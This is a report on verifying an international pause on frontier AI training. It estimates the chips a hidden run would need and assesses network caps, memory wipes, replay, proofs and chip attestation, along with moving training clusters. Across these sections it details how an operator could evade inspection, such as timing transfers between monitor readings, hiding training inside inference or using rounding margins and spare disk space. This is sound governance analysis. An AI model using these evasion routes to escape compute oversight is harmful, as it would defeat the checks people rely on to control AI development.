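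A government can stop its citizens from contacting a foreign inspector much more easily than a bank can stop its employees. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, which would give every employee a chance to speak without having to seek out an inspector. Interviews at declared sites could also reveal hidden ones. If twenty experienced engineers had left a company for jobs nobody could describe, for example, inspectors would have reason to investigate.

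Baker and colleagues consider both methods simple and ready to use but can't say how effective they would be. That depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Smaller projects have an advantage here too, because they employ fewer people.

Intelligence agencies can combine all of this with intercepted messages and hacked records, and they may already know of sites that no public researcher has found. But showing their evidence to the other party or to a neutral inspector may expose the source, so an agency might be confident of a violation that its government can't prove to anyone else.

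Combining detection methods improves the odds of finding a site if the methods fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of finding a site would together have an 88% chance. Real methods are less independent, since a remote underground site with its own power and a carefully chosen staff could evade several at once.

### How many chips would a hidden run need?

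The number of chips a training run needs depends on the size of the run, the speed of the chips and the time available. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a chip delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (about 40% of an H100's peak) performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 of them. They would draw roughly 30 to 45 megawatts, enough for satellites to find the site if nobody disguised it.

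Better algorithms lower the requirement. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could get the same result a year later with about 4,800 chips, which is well below the 10,000 at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. The draft treaty's authors cite a slower estimate of threefold a year, which gives 9,600. Patience helps a cheater too:

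| Chips needed for the same result | In 100 days | In one year |
|---|---|---|
| With today's methods | 29,000 | 7,900 |
| After one year of threefold gains | 9,600 | 2,600 |
| After one year of sixfold gains | 4,800 | 1,300 |
| After two years of sixfold gains | 800 | 220 |

A covert project willing to wait a year could thus use fewer than 10,000 chips even if algorithms didn't improve. The later rows are less certain because efficiency gains might slow during a pause, especially if the agreement also restricted research, and because a covert project would have to learn of new methods or discover them itself.

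A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is not small by current standards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

A hidden run could break some proposed training limits with far fewer chips than the hundreds of thousands at the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. With chips running at the same speed for 100 days, a run would need 290,000 chips to break the highest limit and 290 to break the lowest. A strict limit is therefore much harder to verify than a loose one, though it offers more protection if inspectors can enforce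 it.

Kaplan's statement suggests that tens of thousands of chips could be enough to train a frontier model, if the developer already knew how. A newcomer would need many more for experiments and failed attempts, which the figure of 29,000 doesn't include. A team that had stolen an advanced model's weights might need fewer, since it could skip pretraining and start with reinforcement learning.

The chips don't have to be in one place. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that many sites, each below a treaty's reporting limit, could together exceed its training limit, though at a higher cost than one large cluster.

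### How much compute could a covert project divert?

The most specific public estimates come from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an internationally agreed slowdown. Its median estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. The group thinks an American project could probably divert a similar share, but has studied that case less closely. At the optimistic end of its 80% range, 0.1% of the world's compute would be unmonitored.

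These low percentages depend on how concentrated AI compute is. About 99% of it is in large data centers that governments could declare, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. If governments declared them all, a covert project would be limited to smuggled chips, small sites and whatever it could remove from declared sites unnoticed. The 99% figure is hard to check because Epoch AI's public list accounts for less than half of the world's compute. Owners know much more about their sites than outsiders do, but inspectors would have to rely on them to report it.

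Even a small share of the world's chips would be a lot for inspectors to miss. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a world stock of about 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Of that, 0.5% is 110,000, almost four times what the example run needs, and 0.1% is 22,000, somewhat less than it needs. In the Plan A scenario, the stock reaches about 200 million by the start of 2029, when 0.1% would be 200,000. As the stock grows, inspectors would have to account for a larger share of it to keep the number of hidden chips below a fixed limit.

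The AI Futures Project is not very alarmed by this, because it compares the covert project with its competitors. In one version of its scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, while the monitored projects have around 100 million for research and development. With 200 times as much compute, the monitored projects should stay well ahead. That reasoning works for a slowdown in which they keep advancing, but a few thousand missing chips matter more under a stricter pause. If the monitored projects stopped completely, even a very slow covert project could catch up with them.

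One member of the group estimates a 20% chance that a covert project would overtake the monitored ones, or be on course to, in the first ten years of Plan A. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that "substantial uncertainty" remains.

The 0.5% estimate looks optimistic for an agreement reached soon. The 90% range for smuggled chips alone spans 1.3 million H100 equivalents, about twelve times the 110,000 that a covert project would hold at 0.5% of the 2025 stock. China could declare most of its smuggled chips, hide 110,000, and still report a total that outside analysts would find believable. The 0.5% estimate becomes more plausible after several years, as the old chips wear out and inspectors track nearly all the new ones from the factory.

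## Can inspectors tell whether a running data center is training a model?

No method available in late 2026 can reliably detect training if the operator is determined to cheat. The simplest approach is to limit the traffic between racks, which would make ordinary pretraining extremely slow but barely affect inference. Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to stop because it consists largely of inference. Checking samples of what the chips computed could catch much more, but it still exists only as designs, small experiments and unfinished pilots.

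### Why counting the chips is not enough

Most plans for a pause let chips keep serving customers, so inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are.

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes training harder to detect, because generating the model's attempts at a task is inference and updating the weights takes much less compute. An operator could therefore generate the attempts on monitored chips and update the weights at a hidden site. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that training might continue about as efficiently as before if 95% of a developer's compute generated attempts and a hidden 5% updated the weights.

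China could plausibly hide 5% of its AI compute. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that the country had around 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and a covert project might hold 110,000 of them, or about 5%. So inspectors who establish that a chip is running inference also need to know which model it is running and whether that model has changed.

Verification only needs to slow training on monitored chips until they contribute no more than hidden chips do. If 0.5% of the world's compute is hidden, that means slowing training by a factor of 200, or about 1,000 if only 0.1% is hidden. Any further slowdown brings little benefit, and the inspectors' time is better spent looking for hidden chips.

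Inspectors can't tell from power meters alone, because an operator can shape a chip's power use. In one demonstration, Anthropic's Fable model arranged a small training run so that the chip's power draw roughly traced the outline of a reclining man, and the neural network still learned normally.

### Limiting the network

A large data center usually has a very fast internal network, which lets racks train together, and a slower one that carries customers' requests and the answers. At every training step, the copies of the model have to share their gradients, the corrections calculated for each weight. During inference, a rack mostly receives and sends text.

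Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the bandwidth needed to train and to serve DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up about 1.3 terabytes, so at ten seconds per training step, each copy of the model has to send around 130 gigabytes per second and receive as much. A group of 72 chips serving the same model to customers needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, roughly 100,000 times less.

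Inspectors could use this gap by requiring the operator to remove the fast network and cap the slower one. Removing the fast network alone would probably not be enough, since the slower one may have around a quarter of the fast one's capacity.

Suppose the cap is 10 megabytes per second for each rack, and the operator is training a model with a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, an update is one terabyte, which takes about 28 hours to send. A step that normally takes ten seconds would take more than a day, and a run of 10,000 steps would last about 32 years.

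Some training methods need much less communication because each rack trains its own copy of the model and the racks only occasionally exchange a compressed record of what changed. Published results, applied to the same trillion-parameter model and the same cap, suggest a slowdown of only about tenfold. That figure is very uncertain because the results come from a much smaller model trained with about 20 copies, and a frontier site would need thousands.

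*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by the startup Lucid Computing, gives a much higher estimate for a different case, in which an operator wants to train a model with 60 trillion parameters. Lucid guesses that this is ten times the size of today's largest model. The operator would need at least 350 times as many chips or as much time, and probably 1,000 to 10,000 times as much of one or the other.

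Lucid gets this result with a looser cap of 125 megabytes per second because the data needed to train such a large model would fill the fast memory of 36 to 71 racks, which would have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Lucid would also install a router that sends each request to a random rack, so that a rack could not easily send work to a particular other rack.

The design offers less protection against smaller models. At the 8 bytes per parameter that Lucid assumes for training, one rack's 13.5 terabytes of fast memory could hold a model of about 1.7 trillion parameters. Lucid used an AI model to produce the analysis behind its estimates, which nobody has yet tested on real equipment.

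Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a network limit of 1 megabyte per second, though on just four GPUs in two machines. Ordinary training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic per second, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation, the most demanding kind of inference, peaked at 700 kilobytes per second, still below the limit. A low-communication training method cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which set off the alarm.

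An alarm is easier to evade than a hard cap. The monitor in this test took a reading every 15 seconds, so an operator could try to send data between readings. It also ran as software on the operator's own machines, which could report false numbers. An agreement between rivals would need physical devices on the cables, and inspectors would have to check for hidden wireless links.

The burden on inference is modest for simple text services and greater for AI agents. Under Lucid's design, a rack may only receive requests and return answers, so web searches and code execution have to happen elsewhere. Developers could also no longer debug software inside the rack. Loading a new model exceeds any sensible cap, but inspectors could allow it as an exception after checking the weights on a separate server.

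In return, the operator reveals almost nothing. A device that limits traffic only has to measure its volume, and the data can stay encrypted.

### How strict the checks must be for RL

Network limits do much less against RL because the attempts are mostly text, which fits under the cap. The operator would still have to send updated weights to the racks now and then, but RL can tolerate some delay. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that, with today's algorithms, any one of these stricter checks would probably slow training substantially:

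- an accounting that explains more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory,
- memory wipes every few minutes,
- replay accurate enough to leave less than 0.01% of the output traffic for hidden data.

Inspectors would work out how much computing the declared requests needed and compare it with what the site can do. If the two nearly matched, little capacity would be left for secret work. But chips often use less than half of their arithmetic capacity while a model generates answers, because they spend so much time waiting for data from memory. The operator might have to run dummy calculations to use up the rest, which would waste electricity and could slow the service.

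According to the post, no prototype had met any of these thresholds. Its author at first doubted that anyone could build such checks at short notice, but later judged it feasible and expected some prototypes within a few months. The author also thinks developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that get around the checks, unless AI is already doing much of the research.

### Wiping the memory

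A rack that is secretly training accumulates changes to its model between exchanges. A wipe erases these changes, and the operator then reloads an approved model. To keep the changes, the operator has to move them out of the rack before the next wipe, so wipes work best alongside a network limit.

The inspector also needs proof that the memory is empty. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes a method in which the inspector sends the rack a short starting number, and the rack uses it to calculate a long series of values that fills its memory. The inspector then asks for the values at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply.

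A rack that had stored other data in those locations would have to recalculate the missing values. Amodo's processor could perform about 41,000 calculations in a millisecond, so the firm arranged the series to require at least 65,536 for each missing value. All the devices have to be full at the same time, or the operator could move data from one to another.

Amodo timed the method on Nvidia H200 hardware and used the results to estimate times for a newer, larger GB200 system. Wiping only the working memory would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well would take about 24 hours, because the drive in the test slowed sharply once its fast cache was full. Filling one terabyte took 95 minutes, and the GB200 system has 15 terabytes of disk space.

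By one reading of Amodo's figures, a 24-hour wipe of a full rack might still leave more than 100 terabytes untouched. Most of this is spare capacity inside the drives. Ordinary software can't reach it, but an operator might unlock it by altering the drives' control software. A hundred terabytes could hold about seven full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model, at 14 terabytes each.

Under a cap of 10 megabytes per second, a one-terabyte update takes 28 hours to send, so a daily wipe would erase it before it was fully sent. A 43-minute wipe each day would take up about 3% of the rack's working time, which seems acceptable. A 24-hour wipe each day would leave no time for customers. Both wipe times are far too long for the stricter RL standard, which requires a wipe every few minutes.

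The most promising remedy is to keep the disks outside the racks, so that a wipe only has to cover working memory. The operator could then reload approved models from a central store over a separate fast link. Other researchers suggest briefly cutting a rack's power instead of filling its memory, or having the inspectors' own servers fill racks with random numbers over the fast network, which might take minutes. Amodo plans to study writing to several disks in parallel and wiping part of a system at a time. A wipe exposes no secrets, so the main burden on the operator is the interruption.

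### Recording and replaying the work

Replay means repeating a sample of recorded computations to check that they produced the recorded outputs. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early version for training runs. The developer would save the code, the order of the training data and regular snapshots of the weights, so that inspectors could later verify this record. Most newer designs apply the idea to inference.

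Recording starts with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic passing through a cable. The tap turns the traffic into hashes, or short fingerprints, and sends only those to the inspector, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data. A separate replay server then runs the declared model on the same inputs and compares its outputs with the recorded ones.

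*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing taps where a data center connects to the outside world. If the declared work accounts for all the traffic there, the operator has little opportunity to run anything else and get the results out. Someone still has to decide whether the declared work is allowed.

Replay needs little computing power because checking a small sample of outputs is enough. Suppose the replay server has 1% of the site's computing power but runs at a tenth of the efficiency because its chips differ from the operator's. It can then check 0.1% of the traffic, or one output in 1,000. A single false output would almost certainly escape detection, but an operator that sent 1,000 would have a 63% chance of being caught, and one that sent 3,000 would have a 95% chance.

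A larger site does not need more checks. If about 3,000 checks find no false outputs, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the site's outputs are false, whether it handles a million requests a day or a billion. Lowering that limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 checks.

Sampling works well only if the replay exactly matches the original. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so a replay can differ slightly even when the operator is honest. Current prototypes tolerate differences in about 1% of outputs, 100 times the 0.01% threshold, and an operator could hide data in that margin.

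Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that exact replay is often possible if the operator records the right details, such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. He reproduced the results of several Nvidia chips in software, without using the same hardware. His emulator is still slow, and the method fails if the original software runs certain operations in an unpredictable order. The alternative is to run inference on software that always adds numbers in the same order. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that this reduces speed by about 5%.

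### Whose hardware should do the replay?

If the inspectors trust the replay server, they can be sure which program it runs. They can read the program and check the model against a list of approved models. No general test can determine whether an arbitrary program is training a model, so the parties to an agreement would probably have to approve specific inference software too.

The operator, however, has to load its model, its code and some of its customers' conversations onto a machine it doesn't trust. The operator could limit how fast data can leave that machine. At one kilobit per second, a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years to leak, but a 3,000-character description of a valuable training technique would take 24 seconds.

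If the operator trusts the server instead, its secrets are much safer, but the inspectors can no longer see what program is running. They have to rely on what they can measure from outside, such as the size of the inputs and the time each computation takes.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* tries to avoid this choice by proposing at least three small computing clusters in a sealed area inside the data center, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All of them would check the same sample, and a result could leave the area only if they agreed.

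Both sides would need to trust only simple parts that they can examine, such as the glass splitters that copy light from one fiber into two. Cankaya considers this more realistic than building a chip that both would trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

The fast chips that repeat the calculation don't need to be trusted. A small, secure computer gives them the input but not the output the operator reported, so they can't copy the expected answer.

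Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. His design is a working draft with many open problems. Stray radio signals or power lines could carry data past the taps, and a single failed check might mean cheating or a random hardware fault. Rivals would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate failed checks, because an agreement that treated every fault as a violation would soon collapse.

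Replay would still make RL much harder to hide. A model that changes during training would no longer match the approved copy, so its attempts would fail the check. But replay can't stop a recipient from using genuine answers from an approved model to train another model at a hidden site. Cankaya proposes having AI programs read the sampled outputs for signs of forbidden use, but nobody has yet shown that such programs can withstand deception.

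### Limiting what lies behind each answer

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) offers a way to use hardware that only the operator trusts. It calls a workload compartmentalized if its traffic divides into separate input-output pairs. Each input and output must be below a size limit, and the operator must be able to reproduce each output from its input with limited compute. The model and its software stay fixed throughout.

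Ordinary inference fits this description. A million-token request takes up about 2 megabytes, and the operator can repeat the answer without knowing anything about other customers' requests.

A large training run would far exceed a limit set for inference, because every step depends on the steps before it. To reproduce the weights after the last step, the operator would need either all the training data or a saved copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint. A trillion tokens of training data is a million times as much data as a million-token request, and a full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is about 7 million times as much.

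The inspectors could therefore check that the operator's server produced the right hashes from small enough inputs, within the time allowed, without having to read the program. Reuter and colleagues argue that even a training algorithm designed to evade the test could not pass it while carrying out a frontier run.

This form of replay would probably appeal most to a company worried about secrets, but it has had little scrutiny. The limits have to be tight enough to exclude training but loose enough to allow long documents and video. Methods that adjust only a small part of an existing model need much less data than full training, so they may be harder to exclude. Inspectors would also need a reliable way to measure the server's inputs and computing time without trusting the server.

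### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the private data behind it. An operator could prove, for instance, that an approved model produced a certain answer, and keep the weights secret. Inspectors would not need a replay server.

The obstacle is the overhead of producing proofs. In one experiment with very small models, producing a proof for an output token took more than a million times as long as producing the token. Baker and colleagues estimated an overhead of about 500,000 times for training.

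Proving only a sample of tokens might make this overhead manageable. If an operator set aside 0.1% of its compute for proofs, then at a million-fold overhead it could prove one token in every billion. A cheater could send about a billion false tokens before detection became likely. Those tokens would hold only a few gigabytes of data, too little to transfer a large model.

That calculation leaves out the context, which the proof must also cover because a model's next token depends on all the text before it. With an average context of 10,000 tokens, each proof takes about 10,000 times as much computation, and the operator could prove only one token in 10 trillion. A cheater could then send tens of terabytes, enough for a full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model. Specialists in these proofs expect new methods to reduce the problem.

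Cankaya is more optimistic because he starts from a faster system, zkLLM. It took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass through 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. The pass itself would take roughly a third of a second on that chip, so the overhead is a few thousand times, not a million. He then works out how many of a company's 200,000 chips would have to make proofs:

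| False answers that a clean day rules out, with 95% confidence | Proofs per day | Chips needed, 13-billion-parameter model | Chips needed, model 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.28% | About 1,100 | 10 | 100 |
| More than 0.028% | About 11,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| More than 0.0028% | About 108,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The last column assumes that a model 100 times larger takes only ten times as much computation to prove, a trend measured on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Longer requests would also take more computation. Still, a company that wanted to keep its data center running during a pause would give up little by using 1,000 of its 200,000 chips for verification.

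Another weakness of the faster proofs is that they use whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't exactly match the rounding on AI chips. Tests on several small models suggest that an operator could use this mismatch to hide about 0.3 bits in each token, or perhaps a tenth of the information the token carries. That is around 1,000 times the 0.01% threshold. Programmers have also made mistakes in such proof systems that let false statements pass.

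Alternatives that need less computation provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that relies on statistical patterns in a model's intermediate results. In a second method, two servers run the same computation, and if their results differ, a referee can identify the wrong one in a few steps. This works only if at least one server reports its results correctly. Rivals could each supply a server, but both would then need access to the model.

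Proofs could also help inspectors check training that an agreement allows. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes that the developer publish hashes of its training data, starting weights and model design before the run. During the run, the chips would add hashes of intermediate results while network taps recorded the traffic between machines. Inspectors could then ask for proof that a randomly chosen step followed the declared procedure.

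They estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because the chips would have to calculate in a fixed order. The developer could prove, for example, that a run had stayed below a compute limit. But they expect a working proof of concept to take about three years, and the design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models that use only part of their weights for each token. It is therefore more relevant to the later years of a treaty than to a pause that starts soon.

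### Secure chip features

Inspectors can also get evidence from the chips themselves. Nvidia's H100 and many server processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields code and data from the machine's owner. It can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code and model the operator loaded. This would show inspectors directly whether the data center is training a model, without revealing the weights or slowing inference much.

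Cloud companies already sell the basic technology for attested inference, but according to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock provides it through its public interface, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't document any such option. *Beyond Training* estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement to offer it within two to three years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious about using the technology to enforce rules on AI chips, and says it still needs research and development. The two assessments are compatible because assuring a customer is much easier than convincing a rival government.

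One difficulty is that the chip's owner is also the party under suspicion and can open the machine, while makers of these features have concentrated on attacks through software. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, defeated the memory protection in Intel and AMD server processors by placing a small circuit board, which cost less than 50 euros, between the processor and the memory. The two companies had issued software fixes after an earlier attack by the same team, but the new one exploited the design of the hardware. The researchers did not attack AI chips, but a state could afford much more sophisticated equipment than theirs.

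Inspectors also have to trust the manufacturer. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that the proof depends on how the chip's designer and maker manage the secret keys. A Chinese inspector might reasonably fear that an American manufacturer could help an American data center forge its reports. The workshop account adds that current versions are generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

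*Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* estimates that changing the chip itself to improve verification takes more than two years, so even a finished design could not appear before Nvidia's Feynman generation in 2028. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow six to ten years to develop, certify and install chips secure enough for verification. The millions of chips already in use would remain as they are. The features of today's chips are therefore most useful as an extra obstacle inside a guarded building, where cameras and seals make it harder to tamper with the hardware.

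### What pilot systems have shown by late 2026

Work on all these methods sped up during 2026. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots on real AI hardware. Amodo is building a replay system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The system compares outputs statistically, so they don't need to match exactly. Lucid Computing is running a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment.

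Governments can learn more from Lucid's arrangement than from the other one, because the attacking team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. A rival state would be far more likely to find the weak points than a company testing its own product. Lucid still has to build its traffic-limiting design before the attacking team can test it.

So far, the experiments support the separate parts better than any complete system, and they have been small. Cankaya's exact replay, for example, used a model with only 4 billion parameters. Nobody has publicly combined these methods in a data center with real customers.

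If a pause began in early 2027, inspectors would probably have to start with capped cables, cameras and seals, and add replay later. They could slow the pretraining of larger models a great deal, but would have little technical protection against RL during the first months. An agreement could reduce that risk by banning the riskiest RL and using staff interviews and embedded evaluators to look for it. A company could do the same today without new hardware.

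## What does it take to move a training cluster?

Moving a training cluster can mean copying the job to chips elsewhere, shipping the chips, or building planned capacity in a different place. Copying the job takes about an hour if a suitable cluster is free. Shipping 100,000 chips would probably take a few months, and they would need a site with at least 200 megawatts of power, which typically takes two years to prepare in the United States. Planned capacity is easier to redirect because nobody has installed it yet, but it can't run until the new site has power.

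### Copying the job

A full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up about 14 terabytes, or 112 trillion bits. Copying it over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes about 19 minutes, or 37 if the link reaches only half its rated speed. The destination then needs perhaps another 20 minutes to connect its chips and load the checkpoint.

The training data can follow more slowly, because the run can resume as soon as the next portion has arrived. At 2 bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens of text come to 40 terabytes, which takes 53 minutes to send. Images and video are a bigger problem, since a petabyte takes 22 hours. A company that wanted to be able to move quickly would keep a copy of the data at the second site.

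Software may be harder to move than data, because engineers tune it for a particular chip and network. Anthropic's campus in New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Colossus 1 uses Nvidia's, so a job from one could resume at the other only if engineers had already prepared and tested a version for each. An RL job also needs its practice environments, its scoring programs and the barriers that keep the model off the internet. A hurried move to a cluster without those barriers could recreate the danger that led OpenAI to pause in the summer of 2026.

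The move also puts a second copy of the weights, code and training methods in a building the company may not control. Encryption protects them in transit, but the chips need decrypted weights for ordinary training, so the company has to trust the destination's owner and staff. If the move is part of an agreement, someone has to check that the old site deleted its copy.

The main obstacle is finding an available cluster. By the earlier estimate of $31 million a day for an idle gigawatt, keeping 100,000 chips on standby would cost around $5 million a day, so hardly anyone will do it. A company with several large sites could take chips from inference instead. A smaller company would have to rent chips, possibly from a competitor.

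Contracts can settle some of this in advance. Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) quotes Jesse Marks, head of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, as proposing that critical AI systems be able to shift to allied countries "within minutes of a disruption". That is realistic for inference, which can run on scattered chips. But a frontier training run needs a large block of linked chips, so its contract would have to specify which cluster it would move to and whose work would stop to make room.

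### Forced moves from the Gulf

The 2026 war in the Middle East forced many companies to move their computing at short notice. In March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a near miss damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon's *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict* urged customers to move to other regions and reported that many were already running their applications elsewhere. The research firm DC Byte found that the conflict had affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centers by mid-March, and that operators had rerouted the major workloads, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026).

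Smaller customers managed too, though less smoothly. The business publication EnterpriseAM got its website back by moving to another AWS region and restoring the missing data by hand from its local systems.

In September, AWS said it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. AWS divides each region into separate zones so that a single accident can't destroy everything, but in Bahrain the damage spread across more zones than the design could withstand. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) adds that most customers in both regions had already relocated before that announcement. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that AWS still had no date for reopening the damaged sites.

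The workloads in these accounts were mostly websites, delivery apps and payment services, which need far less hardware than a frontier training run, so they are weak evidence of how easily a training company could find 100,000 free chips in a war. The lesson about backups still applies. A company that kept every checkpoint in one region could lose months of training, while storing another 14 terabytes elsewhere would cost about $350 a month, assuming a monthly price of $25 per terabyte. During a pause, however, inspectors would have to find and seal each extra copy.

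### Shipping the chips

Nobody has publicly documented the move of a complete frontier cluster, so the sequence below is a reconstruction from how the equipment works:

1. Staff stop the jobs, copy out what the owner wants to keep, and wipe the disks. By Amodo's estimate, overwriting the disks in one rack takes about a day, but all the racks can do it at once.
2. Technicians cut the power and disconnect the coolant hoses and network cables, labeling thousands of fibers so that others can reconnect them.
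3. They drain the coolant, since what is left could leak or freeze on the way, and pack each rack upright in a crate that absorbs shocks.
4. The owner obtains export licenses if the chips are leaving the country.
5. Trucks, ships or planes carry the crates.
6. Crews at the new site put the racks in place and reconnect power, cooling and cables.
7. Engineers look for leaks, test every chip and link, and finish with a trial training run.

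NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a guide to the GB200 version of the 72-chip rack, lists 18 trays with four GPUs each, nine trays of switches, a backplane of copper cables, power shelves and coolant pipes. Shipping the rack in one piece makes sense, because removing the trays would mean reassembling and retesting the fast connections between them. Lenovo, which sells a newer version of the rack, says technicians can service its trays without draining the coolant, so replacing a few parts damaged in transit should be fairly quick. Lenovo also tests complete racks at the factory, and the owner of a relocated cluster would have to repeat much of that testing on site.

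Licensing is the least predictable step. Moving chips within the United States doesn't require a license. A US rule of July 2026 lets eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, bring advanced chips into the UAE without one. The Emirati firms G42 and Core42 have the same right only until April 6, 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026).

In November, a new US rule gave cloud companies in Southeast Asia 90 days to apply for licenses and show that no restricted customers were using their chips. Nvidia reportedly told server makers to stop deliveries to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, citing the Financial Times, reports that one executive said nobody knew how to apply. Because access can change this quickly, anyone whose relocation plan depends on a foreign site should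 secure the license before they need it.

### An example with 100,000 chips

At 72 chips per rack, 100,000 chips fill 1,389 racks. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* puts the GB200 rack at 1.36 tonnes and 120 kilowatts, so the cluster weighs about 1,890 tonnes and draws 167 megawatts. Lenovo lists 135 kilowatts for the newer GB300 rack, with peaks of up to 155, which would raise the cluster's power draw to 188 megawatts, with peaks of up to 215.

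Shipping the cluster is manageable. A truck that carries 20 tonnes can take 14 racks, so about 100 trucks could move it. Air freight would take 20 to 25 flights at around 100 tonnes each, with some allowance for packing. At an assumed $5 per kilogram, the flights would cost roughly $10 million. The chips and their systems are worth around $6 billion, and the owner loses about as much as the flights cost for every two days the chips sit idle.

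Labor takes longer. If 50 crews each disconnected two racks a day, they would finish in two weeks. Reinstalling one rack per crew per day would take another four weeks. With packing, transport and testing, two or three months seems plausible for the whole move. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, provides a rough check. It received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 by December. That took six months, but crews there were installing new racks as the factory delivered them and builders finished the halls.

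All of this assumes that the destination is ready. The site would need to supply 200 to 250 megawatts, which is the cluster's 167 megawatts plus 20 to 50% for cooling and other overhead. It would also need equipment to pump coolant through the racks. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* (2025) lists a unit that handles 1.3 megawatts, and the cluster would need about 130 of them. Supermicro also sells smaller units that release the heat into the air, for buildings without cooling towers or a water supply, but each handles only one or two racks.

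Very few places have 200 megawatts of unused power and enough cooling to match. If one is available, the chips could be running again within months. Otherwise they could sit idle for years, so power is much more likely than freight to limit a move.

### How long a new site waits for power

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, estimates that a typical AI data center in the United States takes 24 months from project approval to first operation. The estimate is about 22 months for the UAE, excluding the effects of the war, 34 for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. These periods begin once a project has its main permits and a confirmed source of power. They exclude the time needed to reach full capacity, roughly another year for a 100-megawatt site.

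Chip and data center analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at the delays project by project. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, note that the time from buying land to delivering a data center can exceed four years. The table combines the waits in the two studies:

| Need | Typical wait | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
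| Grid connection | 1 to 3 years in the US on average; up to 7 in Northern Virginia and 10 in the Netherlands | Local utilities and grid operators |
| Large transformers | More than 2 years on average in North America, and up to 5 | Hitachi Energy, GE Vernova, Mitsubishi Electric |
| Gas turbines of 50 megawatts or more | 2 to 3 years, sometimes longer | GE Vernova, which has sold out through 2028, and a few others |
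| Cooling equipment | Probably over a year, like most critical equipment | Vertiv, Schneider Electric and others |
| Construction | Under a year for small prefabricated phases; 13 to 18 months for fast large ones | Specialist developers and the big cloud companies |

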